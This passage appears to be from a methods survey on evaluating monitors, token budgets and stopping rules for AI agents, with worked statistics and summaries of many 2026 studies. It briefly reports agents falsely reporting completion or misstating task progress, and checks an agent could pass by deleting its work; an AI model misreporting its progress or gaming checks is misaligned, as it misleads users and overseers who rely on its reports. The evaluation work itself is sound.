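With one run per task in each arm, only the discordant pairs reveal a difference between the arms. McNemar's test asks how often chance alone would split them so unevenly. If the monitor makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems. A new method solves 8 problems that the old one got wrong, and fails 1 that the old one got right. The methods agree on the other 11, which the test ignores. The chance that nine coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1 is

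$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{9}{0}+\binom{9}{1}}{2^9} = \frac{20}{512} \approx 0.039$$

If one of those nine problems had gone the other way, $p$ would have been 0.18. The two counts are therefore more informative than the p-value, and *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design scientific instruments, reports both. The calculation above is the exact form of the test. A common approximation, based on the chi-squared distribution, is unreliable with few discordant pairs. *ASPI* (2026), which tests agents against hidden instructions, uses the exact form for this reason and reports $p$ as undefined when there are no discordant pairs.

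McNemar's test can mislead when each task has several runs, because it treats every pair of runs as separate evidence. Suppose an agent solves 3 of 50 tasks every time without the monitor and fails them every time with it, while its results on the other 47 never vary. Ten runs per task in each arm then produce 30 discordant pairs, all in the same direction, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about two in a billion. But all the evidence comes from three tasks, and another set of 50 might have contained none like them.

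A task-level bootstrap takes this into account:

1. For each task, subtract the success rate without the monitor from the success rate with it.
2. Draw 50 tasks at random from the 50, allowing the same task to come up more than once, and average their differences.
3. Repeat the draw 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

The bootstrap keeps all runs of a task together, so extra repeats aren't counted as extra tasks. In this example, the interval runs from no loss to a loss of 14 points. The bootstrap also doesn't require pairing individual runs across the two arms. But it needs a reasonable number of tasks. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which tests tool interfaces designed for agents, resampled by task but had only eight groups of tasks in one analysis, so it treated that result as suggestive.

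### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no harm"

Suppose an agent solves 300 of 500 tasks without a monitor and 296 with it. With the monitor, it fails 77 tasks that it solved without it, and solves 73 that it failed without it. McNemar's test finds no significant difference ($p = 0.81$), but the 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 4.0. A test of this size would miss a real 3-point loss more than three times out of four.

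In a non-inferiority test, the team sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and concludes that the monitor is acceptable only if the data rule out a larger one. It checks whether the lower end of the 95% interval is above minus the margin, which is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. With a 3-point margin, an interval from −2.1 to +1.5 passes. An interval from −2.8 to −0.4 also passes, even though it shows a real loss, because the loss is smaller than the margin. The interval above, from −5.6 to +4.0, fails, but this doesn't show that the monitor is harmful.

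The number of task pairs depends on the share of discordant pairs $d$ and the margin $\delta$. If the monitor truly has no effect and the team wants an 80% chance of passing the test,

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.30}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}600$$

That is about 5,200 runs for an agent whose results differ on 30% of tasks from one attempt to the next, like the 60% agent in the earlier examples. Other assumptions change the number a great deal:

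| Discordant pairs | Margin | True effect of the monitor | Task pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 points | None | 2,600 |
| 10% | 3 points | None | 870 |
| 30% | 5 points | None | 940 |
| 30% | 3 points | 1-point loss | 5,900 |
| 30% | 1 point | None | 23,500 |

Few teams have 2,600 different tasks. Running 520 tasks five times in each arm gives about the same precision if the monitor affects every task equally. If its effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, that precision takes about 610 tasks, again with five runs in each arm. Using different tasks in the two arms would take about 4,200 tasks per arm instead of 2,600 shared ones.

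### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on what the monitor is worth. In the earlier shadow test, it saved a net 12 cents per run. If a solved task is worth $20, a 0.6-point drop in the success rate cancels that saving, and a 3-point drop costs 60 cents per run, five times the saving. Ruling out a drop of more than 0.6 points would take about 65,000 task pairs, which hardly any team could afford. A 3-point margin makes sense only for monitors that save much more money or prevent serious damage.

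In *ETA*, Mitra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose their margin differently. ETA predicts an agent's next tool call and runs it early. Once the prediction is stable and the tool's result is ready, it cuts the model's reasoning short but lets the run continue. Mitra and colleagues compared ETA with four other set-ups in which the agent's decisions should all have been the same. One ran the agent normally, two used existing methods of calling tools early, and one ran ETA without cutting the reasoning short. In four comparisons between these set-ups, the share of correct actions differed by 1.16 to 3.18 points. Mitra and colleagues chose the largest difference, 3.18 points, as their margin before they looked at ETA's own effect.

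ETA scored 2.02 points above the main baseline, and the lower bound of the one-sided 95% interval was −2.22, so it passed. Comparisons that should show no change are useful for learning how small an effect an experiment can detect, but they are a poor basis for setting a margin because a noisier experiment gets a more generous one. Mitra and colleagues are careful to conclude only that any loss is smaller than the experiment can detect, but a loss that small may still be more than a user would accept.

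Their results also depend heavily on the choice of control. ETA beat its own switched-off version by 4.48 points, with a lower bound above zero, but beat one of the existing methods by only 0.87 points, with a lower bound of −3.11. At the stricter 2.5% level, that bound would be about −3.9 and ETA would fail the comparison. Only 26 to 30 of the 155 tasks succeeded in each set-up, so the study scored 692 separate actions instead of task success. This provided more data, but an agent that gets nine out of ten actions right may still fail the task.

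### What each control arm isolates

An arm without a monitor is enough to measure the total effect. Finding out where the effect comes from takes other controls:

| Control arm | What happens at a trip | What the monitored arm's difference from it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | There are no trips | The total effect, including delay and added text |
| Shadow mode | The monitor logs the trip and does nothing | The effect of the response |
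| Placebo message | The agent receives a neutral message of the same length and form | The effect of what the real message contains |
| Random interventions | The agent receives the real message equally often, but at random moments | The value of the monitor's timing |

Comparing the controls with one another is also useful. A difference between shadow mode and no monitor means the monitor's presence affects the agent, and a difference between the placebo and shadow mode means the interruption itself affects it. The random arm should match both the number and timing of the messages, since a message near the end of a run can change little. Later sections describe an experiment with placebo budgets and one that matched a critic's rate of intervention.

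The natural control for a restart is an ordinary second attempt with the same budget. *Repair or Resample?* gave each method three attempts to rescue a failed run. Asking the system to reflect on its failure, or adding a critic, did slightly worse than running it again in all six comparisons, though none of the differences was significant. Without the plain reruns, every run rescued by reflection would have looked like a benefit of reflecting. Intervening at the step that looked suspicious beat its controls in all 15 comparisons.

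Sheng and colleagues used several controls to test what caused their robot software's effect on success. The software improved success on one of four tasks, by 13.5 points. When it took over in episodes that had failed without it, 63.5% succeeded, but 43.2% also succeeded when the robot simply tried again. On the first third of the episodes for this task, pausing the arm, or moving it the same way every time, changed success by less than 2 points, so interruption alone did not explain the gain. But a timer that moved the arm back to an earlier position, with no learned detector or correction, raised success by 15.3 points. Sheng and colleagues found no difference between the timer and the full system, but did not call them equivalent because some intervals extended beyond their 5-point margin.

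### A rescue message that helped one model and hurt another

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, tested a message to hacking agents against a placebo. In a simulated network, the agent had to find a generated value, take eight more actions and then use the value to reach the final result. In a first set of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find the value. Judging from the logs, this was probably because it kept trying to log in through SSH, a remote-login service, instead of looking through the web services.

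The researchers wrote a rescue message that explained which services were web services and which was SSH, and a placebo with the same number of bytes and lines but no useful information. In each of 92 versions of the network, the agent ran once with the rescue message, once with the placebo and once with no message. Both messages arrived after the second completed command, whether or not the run was going badly, so the study tests a message's content, not a monitor's timing. The researchers chose the sample size based on the number and direction of disagreements they expected. They then repeated the experiment unchanged on a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

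| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value with the rescue message | 83 of 87 | 72 of 91 |
| Found the value with the placebo | 57 of 87 | 90 of 91 |
| Found it only with the rescue message / only with the placebo | 29 / 3 | 1 / 19 |
| Finished the task with the rescue message | 82 of 87 | 28 of 91 |
| Finished the task with the placebo | 56 of 87 | 40 of 91 |

The warning message helped the older model find the value but hindered the newer one, and both effects are very unlikely to be due to chance ($p$ below 0.0001 for each). A team that tested the warning on the older model and kept it after upgrading would have made its agent worse. The experiment doesn't explain why the effect reversed.

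The newer model's final success rate was 30.8% with the rescue message and 44.0% with the placebo ($p = 0.08$). The interval around that 13-point drop runs from a loss of about 27 points to almost exactly zero, so the result is much better evidence of harm than of safety, even though the drop is not statistically significant.

For the older model, the size of the effect depended on the control. The rescue message raised the share of runs that found the value by 30 points compared with the placebo, but by 23 points compared with no message. Runs with the placebo did 8 points worse than runs without a message. That could be chance, since the difference went the other way in a pilot with five networks, but it could also mean that an irrelevant message distracts the agent.

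A software fault ended five of the placebo runs, two of the runs without a message and none of the rescue runs. The original plan had no rule for this, so Shao and colleagues decided, before looking at any outcomes, to leave out the affected pairs. They also repeated the test twice, counting the five placebo runs first as all successful and then as all failed, and the conclusion held both times.

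### Planting an effect to check the test

A null result is informative only if the test would have detected an effect large enough to matter. Bounite and Iklassov checked this by planting effects of known size. They ran an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B agent over their benchmark twelve times, with a different random order of tools each time. Then they randomly assigned six runs to each arm, randomly chose some cases, and changed the results of those cases in one arm as if a defence had stopped the attacks. They repeated this 2,000 times and counted how often each analysis method detected the planted effect.

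| Planted effect | Six passes per arm, randomisation test | One pass per arm, McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| 2 points | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| 3 points | 100% | 29.5% |

The randomisation test compares the observed difference between the arms with the differences that arise when the twelve passes swap arms in every possible way. Much of its advantage comes from having six times as much data. The planted effect is also a little too consistent, because it affects the same cases in every pass, while a real monitor would affect some of them only some of the time. All the samples come from the same twelve passes, so the percentages are illustrative.

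Any team with A/A runs can do the same before it tests a monitored arm. It splits the runs into two arms at random, turns successes into failures in one arm until its success rate has dropped by 3 points, and runs its planned analysis. For a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin, the analysis should accept the simulated monitor in no more than about 2.5% of such trials.

In the same study, a cautious test would have missed the effect of a defence that repeated the user's task after every tool result. In single passes, the defence appeared to lower the attacks' success rate by 4.5 or 1.8 points, depending on the seed. Bounite and Iklassov's strictest test could not attribute such a small difference to the defence, but they point out that this does not mean the defence had no effect. They ran a new test with eight fresh tool orders, each used with and without the defence, and found a drop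 of 4.8 points ($p = 0.016$).

### Looking only at runs in which the monitor tripped

Most monitors trip on a minority of runs, so comparing all runs dilutes their effect. If a monitor trips on 20% of runs and its warning lowers success among them by 15 percentage points, overall success falls by 3 points. Analyzing the tripped runs separately makes sense, but the obvious way to do it is wrong.

Suppose all tasks are equally hard and the monitor does nothing when it trips. It trips on 20% of runs. Of those, 40% succeed, compared with 65% of the rest, so the overall success rate is 60%. An analyst might take the monitored runs on which the monitor tripped and compare them with the control runs of the same tasks. The monitored runs were already going badly, and 40% of them succeed. The control runs are fresh attempts, most of which went normally, so about 60% of them succeed.

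| How the analyst chooses the runs | With the monitor | Without it | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that tripped in the monitored arm | 40% | 60% | −20 points |
| Tasks that did not trip in the monitored arm | 65% | 60% | +5 points |
| Runs that tripped, from each arm's own log | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Runs that did not trip, from each arm's own log | 65% | 65% | 0 |

The last two rows are correct because the same monitor runs in both arms, in shadow mode in the control arm, and logs trips in the same way. The arms don't differ until the first trip, so the tripped runs in one arm are comparable to those in the other. This applies only to the first trip, because a warning can affect whether the monitor trips again. If the success rates of runs without a trip differ between the arms by more than chance would explain, something other than the monitor's response to a trip is causing the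 difference.

Shao and colleagues could safely restrict their main analysis to pairs in which both runs reached the point where the message was due, because the arms were identical until then. They also tried sending a message later in the task, but both runs got that far in only two of five pairs. All four of those runs succeeded, whether they received the rescue message or the placebo, so that trial showed almost nothing about the message's effect.

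A more efficient design runs the live monitor on every task and, when it first trips, randomly assigns the agent to get the warning, the placebo or nothing. With the figures above and two equally likely responses, ruling out an overall loss of 3 points requires ruling out a 15-point loss among tripped runs. That takes about 340 tripped runs, or 1,700 runs in total, compared with 5,200 for the full comparison. The test would need more runs if trips clustered on a few tasks. Because the monitor is on in every run, this design can't detect any effect it has before it trips. A team that suspects such an effect still needs some runs without the monitor.

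### A checklist for reading someone else's comparison

- **How often did the monitor intervene?** *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), which tests whether agents' confidence signals can trigger useful corrections, found from this figure that one of its own comparisons had tested nothing.
- **Could the test have found an effect?** A monitor can rescue only runs that would have failed and ruin only runs that would have succeeded. The same paper started with 60 errors to correct, while detecting a 5-point effect would have taken 157 discordant pairs.
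- **How many pairs changed in each direction?** If a paper gives only the two success rates, nobody can tell whether the monitor changed 10 results or 200.
- **What loss does the interval still allow?** Ignore the phrase "no significant difference" and compare the bad end of the interval with the loss you could accept.
- **Who chose the margin, when, and why?** A margin based on noise, or chosen after the results came in, doesn't show that the loss is acceptable.
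- **How many different tasks were there?** Five runs of 100 tasks are not 500 tasks, and the interval should reflect that.
- **Did both arms have the same model version, harness, time limit and total compute, at the same time?** A baseline from a leaderboard or from last month doesn't count.
- **How many runs started, and how many did the authors analyse?** Look for crashes and timeouts in each arm separately.
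- **Do the results for tripped runs use both arms' logs?** If the authors picked tasks by what happened in the monitored arm, disregard that part.
- **Is there a control for the explanation as well as the effect?** An arm without a monitor can't show that the monitor's timing or the wording of its warning made the difference.
- **How many comparisons did the authors make?** *NeutronGym* has more than a dozen without a correction, and asks readers to treat only those with $p$ below 0.001 as confirmed.

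## Budgets, step limits and fixed stopping rules

Unlike the failure predictors in the next section, rules that stop a run at a fixed limit or when the agent signals that it has finished need no training. A fixed limit applies whether or not the agent is making progress, so the number of successes lost depends mainly on how high the limit is.

### How a cap ends a run

A step limit can be enforced with a counter, but a token cap is harder to enforce because the length of the model's next reply isn't known in advance. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes software that, before each call, adds up the tokens used so far, the estimated size of the next input and a reserve of 512 tokens for the reply. If the total exceeds the cap, the run ends. For example, under a cap of 1,532 tokens, an agent that has used 700 and needs 400 for its next input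 would reach 1,612 with the reserve, so the run ends with more than half the budget unused.

Token use also grows faster than the number of steps, because the model rereads the whole record at every step. If the record starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per step, 100 steps take 10.4 million tokens of input, and the first 70 steps take half of that. Halving this agent's token cap would therefore remove only its last 30 steps.

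The software must also handle unfinished work. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) set aside part of the budget so that an agent stopped mid-attempt still leaves a written handover. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gave small coding agents five minutes per task and graded whatever edits they had made by then. Of the 184 runs that lasted the full five minutes, 5 solved the task, 86 left edits that failed the tests, and 93 left nothing to test.

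### What the logs of capped runs leave out

As with any early stop, the log of a capped run doesn't show how the run would have ended, so we can't tell from it which failures the cap caused.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows how a turn limit can distort a comparison. The researchers gave Kimi K3 five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with descriptions that varied in detail, and limited each run to 60 turns. The limit stopped 112 runs, most often those with sparse descriptions, because they took more turns. When the researchers repeated the 112 runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 finished. Some of the repeats might have finished within 60 turns anyway, since they were new runs, but the original data would still have made sparse descriptions look worse than they were.

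Shadow mode also works for caps, but only for caps lower than the one used in the runs. *SWE-smith* (2025) ran its agent once with a limit of 75 steps and assumed that a run that succeeded after $n$ steps would have failed under any limit below $n$. This assumption holds if the agent doesn't know the limit and unfinished work scores nothing.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens each, then tested them without that limit. Some agents improved substantially, but the budget did not cause many of the weak results. One agent saw only the beginning of a file, concluded that the file held 49 items when it held millions, and declared the task complete with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

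### A placebo-controlled test of a token budget

Nabi and colleagues ran the most careful experiment on how a budget affects an agent's success, with 5,835 runs of two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and the much smaller Qwen3-4B. In each run, the agent received a short Python program with a bug and replied with a complete corrected version. It then received only the number of hidden tests the new version had passed, and could try again, up to ten turns in all.

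The main comparison used the larger model on 136 tasks from HumanEvalFix, a set of buggy functions. The model attempted each task four times in each of five conditions, for 544 runs per condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens. The placebo was the neutral sentence, which said that the agent's task was part of a batch of automated program-repair evaluations.

| Condition | Solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
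|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| No cap, but the agent is told it has a budget | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Silent cap | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap with a neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap with the budget announced | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The silent cap lowered the success rate by 20.0 points (95% interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens per solved task by a factor of nearly twelve. With the cap, 253 runs failed, compared with 144 without it, so the cap caused a net 109 failures. This number could not have been worked out from a log of the capped runs alone, because all 253 failed runs ended at the cap.

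Most of the token savings came from runs that failed anyway. The "uncapped" agent had a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. Of its 144 failed runs, 136 reached that limit, and those runs used most of the tokens in that condition. A cap several times higher than 1,532 tokens would probably have kept much of the savings and lost fewer successes.

### Does it help to tell the agent?

Announcing the budget raised success by 4.4 points compared with the silent cap ($p = 0.014$). The placebo, a neutral sentence that didn't mention a budget, raised it by 7.2 points, so the 4.4-point gain is not evidence that the agent used the budget information to plan its work. Compared with the neutral sentence, the announcement lowered success by 2.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7.

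The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that knowing the budget helped. Under a tighter cap, agents told their budget did 4.2 points worse than agents given the neutral sentence, and the interval just excluded zero. Nabi and colleagues call the two sentences equivalent at the main cap because the interval lies within 10 points of zero. That margin is wide enough to allow a loss of 6 points, which would matter to most users.

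The neutral sentence may have helped because any additional sentence changes this model's replies, or because it mentioned an evaluation. The study can't separate these explanations because its main comparison tested only one neutral sentence. The uncapped agent also did 2.9 points better when told it had a budget, but that comparison had no placebo.

Nabi and colleagues also tried showing the agent a countdown of its remaining tokens after each turn. The agent solved 58.0% of its tasks with the countdown and 58.7% with an irrelevant line in its place. With three other wordings of the announcement, it solved between 54.3% and 58.7%. These tests had only 138 runs per condition, too few to detect small effects.

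### How far the result reaches

The researchers set very tight caps based on the cost of a single attempt, and the main cap allowed roughly two attempts. On a second set of 18 small programs, the larger model solved 63.0% of its tasks with a budget for one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. Success was still rising at the highest cap, so the 20-point loss under a budget of about two attempts can't be generalized to other budgets.

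A cap may lower success more for weaker agents and on harder tasks. Qwen3-4B solved 4 of 36 tasks without a cap and none in 108 capped runs. When the researchers made the bugs in 46 of the tasks harder to fix by renaming functions, the difference in success between the uncapped agent and the capped agent with the neutral sentence grew from 15.8 to 25.0 points.

The agent in this experiment also had little opportunity to economise, since it wrote one complete program each turn. An agent in a large repository can choose how many files to read before it starts editing, so it might make better use of a budget. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) showed its agents how many of their 120 commands they had used, because otherwise they tended to use them all exploring and submit nothing. The study mentions this tendency only to explain its set-up and gives no measured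 comparison.

Asking an agent to stop early can also make it fail. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, tested an instruction that set a narrow scope and a stopping rule. It did no measurable harm on clearly specified tasks. On an ambiguous task, the agent failed the hidden tests in 3 of 5 runs with the instruction and in none of 5 without it. In the failed runs, it never opened the file that contained the requirements. Five runs per arm are too few to rule out chance, but it is plausible that the instruction kept the agent from looking further. Asking an agent to economize may also save little, even when it does no harm. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), telling a coding agent to keep its reasoning short cut costs by 13% to 23% in a pilot but by 3.9% in a larger test on new tasks.

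### Turn limits on repository-scale coding

*More with Less*, by Gao and Peng, tested looser limits on SWE-bench with Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. They measured how many turns each agent used without a limit, then set a limit at the number of turns within which three quarters of the runs had finished (the 75th percentile) and reminded the agents of it. Costs fell by 24% to 68%, and the abstract describes the effect on solve rates as "minimal".

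*Done, But Still Working* applied a limit at the same percentile, the 75th, to five sets of recorded runs by Qwen3.6-27B and found a much larger drop in success. Counting every run that reached the limit as a failure lowered success by 8 to 16 percentage points and saved only 13% to 21% of the cost. The limit stops about a quarter of all runs, so roughly a third to two thirds of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

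Most of those runs already had a working patch when they reached the limit. When *Done, But Still Working* submitted the patch as it stood, the largest loss was 4.3 points and the saving was the same. Submitting the existing patch therefore recovered more success than most changes to the limit would have.

The two studies used different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The reminders may also have led the agents in *More with Less* to finish sooner. Recorded runs of agents without reminders can't show this effect, so testing for it would require live runs that compare the reminders with an irrelevant reminder as a placebo.

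A percentile of all run lengths is a poor guide to the loss in task success because it determines how many runs the limit stops but not how many of those would have succeeded. A limit at the 75th percentile stops 25% of runs, so the loss could be anywhere from zero, if all of them would have failed, to 25 percentage points, if all of them would have succeeded.

### Success as a function of the budget

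The loss from a cap depends on how many steps or tokens the successful runs need. Let $S(t)$ be the share of all runs that have succeeded by budget $t$. If a cap $c$ replaces a higher limit $L$ and unfinished runs count as failures, then

$$\text{loss} = S(L) - S(c)$$

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured $S(t)$ for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows the average gain in success from raising the token budget above the highest level commonly used on each benchmark.

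| Benchmark | Common budget | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repository coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

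Read from right to left, these figures show how much a cap at the common budget lowers scores. Limiting an agent to 16 million tokens on SWE-bench Pro lowers its score by almost nothing, while limiting it to 1 million on FrontierMath lowers it by about 12 points. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain from a larger budget varied a lot between models.

The curves don't show how a normal product would behave. The agents could submit many answers, and a run counted as solved if any of them was correct. Additional tokens could therefore never lower success, although they sometimes do in ordinary use. In half of the runs, the agent also learned whether each answer was right.

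How sensitive a benchmark looks to the budget can depend on where the cap is. UK AISI reports that performance on software tasks, including TerminalBench, rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. According to the table, little of the gain on TerminalBench came after 7.3 million tokens.

Hacking tasks seem to have no comparable level above which a cap barely lowers success. UK AISI found that about 8% of the tasks in its suite were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Halving the cap would therefore lower the success rate by about the same amount whether the cap started at 2 million tokens or 50 million. However, one model in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) often reached its token limit on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks,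 but gained almost nothing from a much larger limit.

Even when success keeps rising, extra tokens may be better used on new attempts than on a longer run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Results kept improving, but beyond a certain point, separate sessions improved them more per additional token than continuing one session. A cap near that point could raise success if the remaining tokens go to new attempts and the team can reliably choose the best result.

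A cap that suits one model may not suit its successor. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually solved more of the hard tasks when they had a large budget. A team that keeps its old cap after upgrading may lose much of the improvement.

### Choosing a cap

Suppose a team runs its agent 200 times with a limit of 100 steps, and 120 runs succeed. For simplicity, unfinished work scores nothing. The team sorts the runs by the step at which they ended:

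| Steps at the end | Average steps | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| 21–30 | 26 | 36 | 8 |
| 31–40 | 36 | 24 | 10 |
| 41–60 | 50 | 20 | 16 |
| 61–80 | 70 | 7 | 14 |
| 81–100 | 95 | 3 | 28 |

It can now calculate the effect of each lower cap. The runs took 9,093 steps in total. A cap of 60 steps, for example, would have shortened 21 runs by an average of 10 steps and 31 runs by an average of 35, removing 1,295 steps in all.

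| Cap | Success rate | Steps saved | Extra steps per additional success at the next higher cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33.0% | 42% | 45 |
| 40 | 45.0% | 30% | 70 |
| 60 | 55.0% | 14% | 119 |
| 80 | 58.5% | 5% | 155 |
| 100 | 60.0% | 0% | Unknown |

The 60-step cap is close to the 75th percentile of all runs, and it lowers the success rate by 5 points. A cap at the 95th percentile of successful runs alone, about 70 steps here, would keep 95% of the team's successes.

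The last column is more useful for deciding how much to spend. At 3 cents per step, raising the cap from 80 to 100 uses 155 more steps, or $4.65, per additional solved task. If a solved task is worth $20, the team should keep the cap at 100 and test a higher one. If it is worth $3, the best cap in the table is 60, because going from 60 to 80 costs $3.57 per additional solved task. Later steps usually cost more than early ones, so a real calculation should use the cumulative cost of each run at each step.

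The end of the distribution matters most for a loose cap and is the hardest part to measure. Only 3 of the 200 runs succeeded after step 80. The 95% interval for that share is 0.3% to 4.3%, so each additional success could cost from about $1.60 to over $20. A more precise estimate would require more long runs.

Different kinds of tasks may also need different caps. If most of the successes after step 60 are database migrations, a single cap at 60 would mainly cause migrations to fail. Before choosing a cap based on average results, the team should check which tasks would fail because of it.

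### Ending the run when the agent reports that it has finished

A cap ends a run regardless of the task's state. Many systems also let the agent report that it has finished, which saves money only if the reports are reliable. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had customer-service agents end each message with a tag for the current stage of the task, then compared the tags with the actual state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before they took any action and after the task was complete. In between, they were right at most 11.5% of the time, and most of their errors were naming a stage that had already passed.

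GPT-6 Astra made a different mistake, often failing to tag finished tasks as complete. If formatting errors are ignored, all its tags were correct while it was working, but only 48% were correct once the task was complete. Software that waited for the completion tag would often let a run continue after the task was finished.

The researchers then compared two ways of ending a session, using 12 scripted two-step tasks, eight models and 576 runs per method. In the first, every message to the user had to contain a progress marker, and the session ended if the marker was missing or indicated completion. In the second, the session ended if the agent replied without calling a tool and the scripted user had nothing to add. The agents completed 40.8% of the tasks with the marker and 53.8% without it, a difference of 13.0 percentage points (interval 7.1 to 19.4).

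This doesn't show that the stopping rule itself caused the difference. Only agents using the first method received instructions about markers, and those instructions may have changed how they worked. Much of the difference also comes from one model, Qwen3.5-35B, which usually left out the marker and completed 2 of 72 tasks with the first method and 51 with the second. Without that model, the difference shrinks from 13 points to about 5.

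Missing markers ended 22.7% of the runs in the marker group, while false reports of completion ended only 1.6%. A system that asked for a missing marker instead of ending the session might have avoided most of the loss from missing markers.

Replaying recorded runs comes closer to isolating the effect of the stopping rule. The researchers applied two rules to the same 336 stored runs. The marker rule ended 114 runs correctly, and a rule that ignored the markers and checked the state of the task directly ended 164 correctly. The agent's behaviour was the same in both cases, so the 50 additional correct endings came from the change of rule.

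How the software responds to an unfinished task can matter even more. In another live test, the software checked the task's state and prompted the agent to continue. The agents completed 40.8% of the tasks with one version of the prompt and 81.1% with another that also let them fill in missing details with default values.

### Requiring evidence before the agent may stop

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a stricter rule, under which the agent may finish only if it links every required part of its answer to a successful tool result in the log. A program checks that each result concerns the right item and date, then recalculates the answer from the logged data. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

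Liu compared this rule with a controller based on existing software, in which a critic approves answers on weaker grounds. The main analysis covered 22 artificial data tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two dates. Liu ran each task three times starting with complete evidence and three times starting with some evidence missing. Of the 66 runs that started with missing evidence, the controller ended 40 too early and the evidence rule ended none too early.

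That large difference produced only a few more correct answers. In 132 runs per method, the agents completed 97 tasks with sufficient evidence under the evidence rule and 92 under the controller. This is a gain of 3.8 points (interval 0 to 9.1), so the rule easily passed the non-inferiority test, which allowed it to be up to 10 points worse. Neither method continued a task that was already finished, which implies that about 31 of the 66 unfinished runs ended correctly under the evidence rule and 26 under the controller. In most of the other runs that the evidence rule continued, the agent did not find the missing evidence within the limit of four decisions.

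Preventing an early stop therefore often turned a false success into a visible failure. That doesn't raise the success rate, but it helps a user who would otherwise have relied on the answer. The rule added an average of 0.9 turns and 4,653 tokens per run.

Liu also tested a language model that read the whole log and decided whether the agent could stop. It ended 18 of the 66 unfinished runs too early and kept 21 of the 66 finished ones going. It was more cautious than the controller and completed fewer tasks, with only 64 of its 132 runs ending in a supported answer.

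The evidence rule had favourable conditions. Someone had written down in advance exactly what each answer had to contain, and most of the planted errors were kinds the program was designed to catch. Many real tasks have no such list of requirements. Checks can also be badly written. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their own released software that passed when what they were meant to check was missing, so an agent could satisfy them by deleting its work.

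## Monitors that predict failure and end the run

A fixed cap stops every run at the same step, however well it is going. A failure predictor is meant to stop only the runs that are going to fail, and to stop them early. Published tests usually report large savings in compute and a small loss of success. Most of them used recordings of complete runs to calculate what would have happened if the monitor had stopped some of them early. This method is sound when the monitor only stops runs, so the reported savings are believable for the tasks tested. It is less clear whether a fixed cap would have saved as much, or whether a second attempt at the stopped tasks would go any better.

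### How a predictor learns from finished runs

Researchers train the predictor on finished runs whose outcomes are known. They cut each run off after step 1, after step 2 and so on, and label each partial run with the outcome of the whole run. If a run failed after 40 steps, its first three steps count as an example of failure, even if the agent made its mistake at step 30. The predictor therefore learns how often similar partial runs went on to fail, rather than how to recognise a mistake.

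Long runs produce more pieces than short ones, so they would dominate the training if every piece counted equally. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving every run the same total weight. The alternative is to train a separate predictor for each step, using only the runs that reached that step. Either way, the test should use tasks or agents that the predictor has not seen, depending on which will be new when the monitor is in use.

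The inputs differ a good deal in cost and in the access they require:

- **Hidden activations** are the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. A simple formula, logistic regression, can weigh the few thousand numbers from one layer and turn them into a probability of failure. This requires access to the model's internals.
- **Token probabilities** show how likely the model considered each token it wrote. Pham and colleagues use the ten lowest at each step, since a very unlikely token may indicate that the model was unsure.
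- **Features of the steps so far** include how many files the agent has edited, when it first ran a test, how many steps have passed since the last error, and whether it is repeating itself. Shi and colleagues use 115 of these, plus numerical summaries of the text.
- **A model's own judgement** needs no training. The monitor simply asks a language model whether the run should continue.

### The abort cascade

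*Doomed from the Start* contains the most detailed test of a monitor that uses activations. The monitor is a cascade, a series of checks with one after each of the first six rounds. A round is one action by the agent and the environment's response. At each check, the monitor calculates a failure score from the activations and ends the run if the score exceeds that round's threshold.

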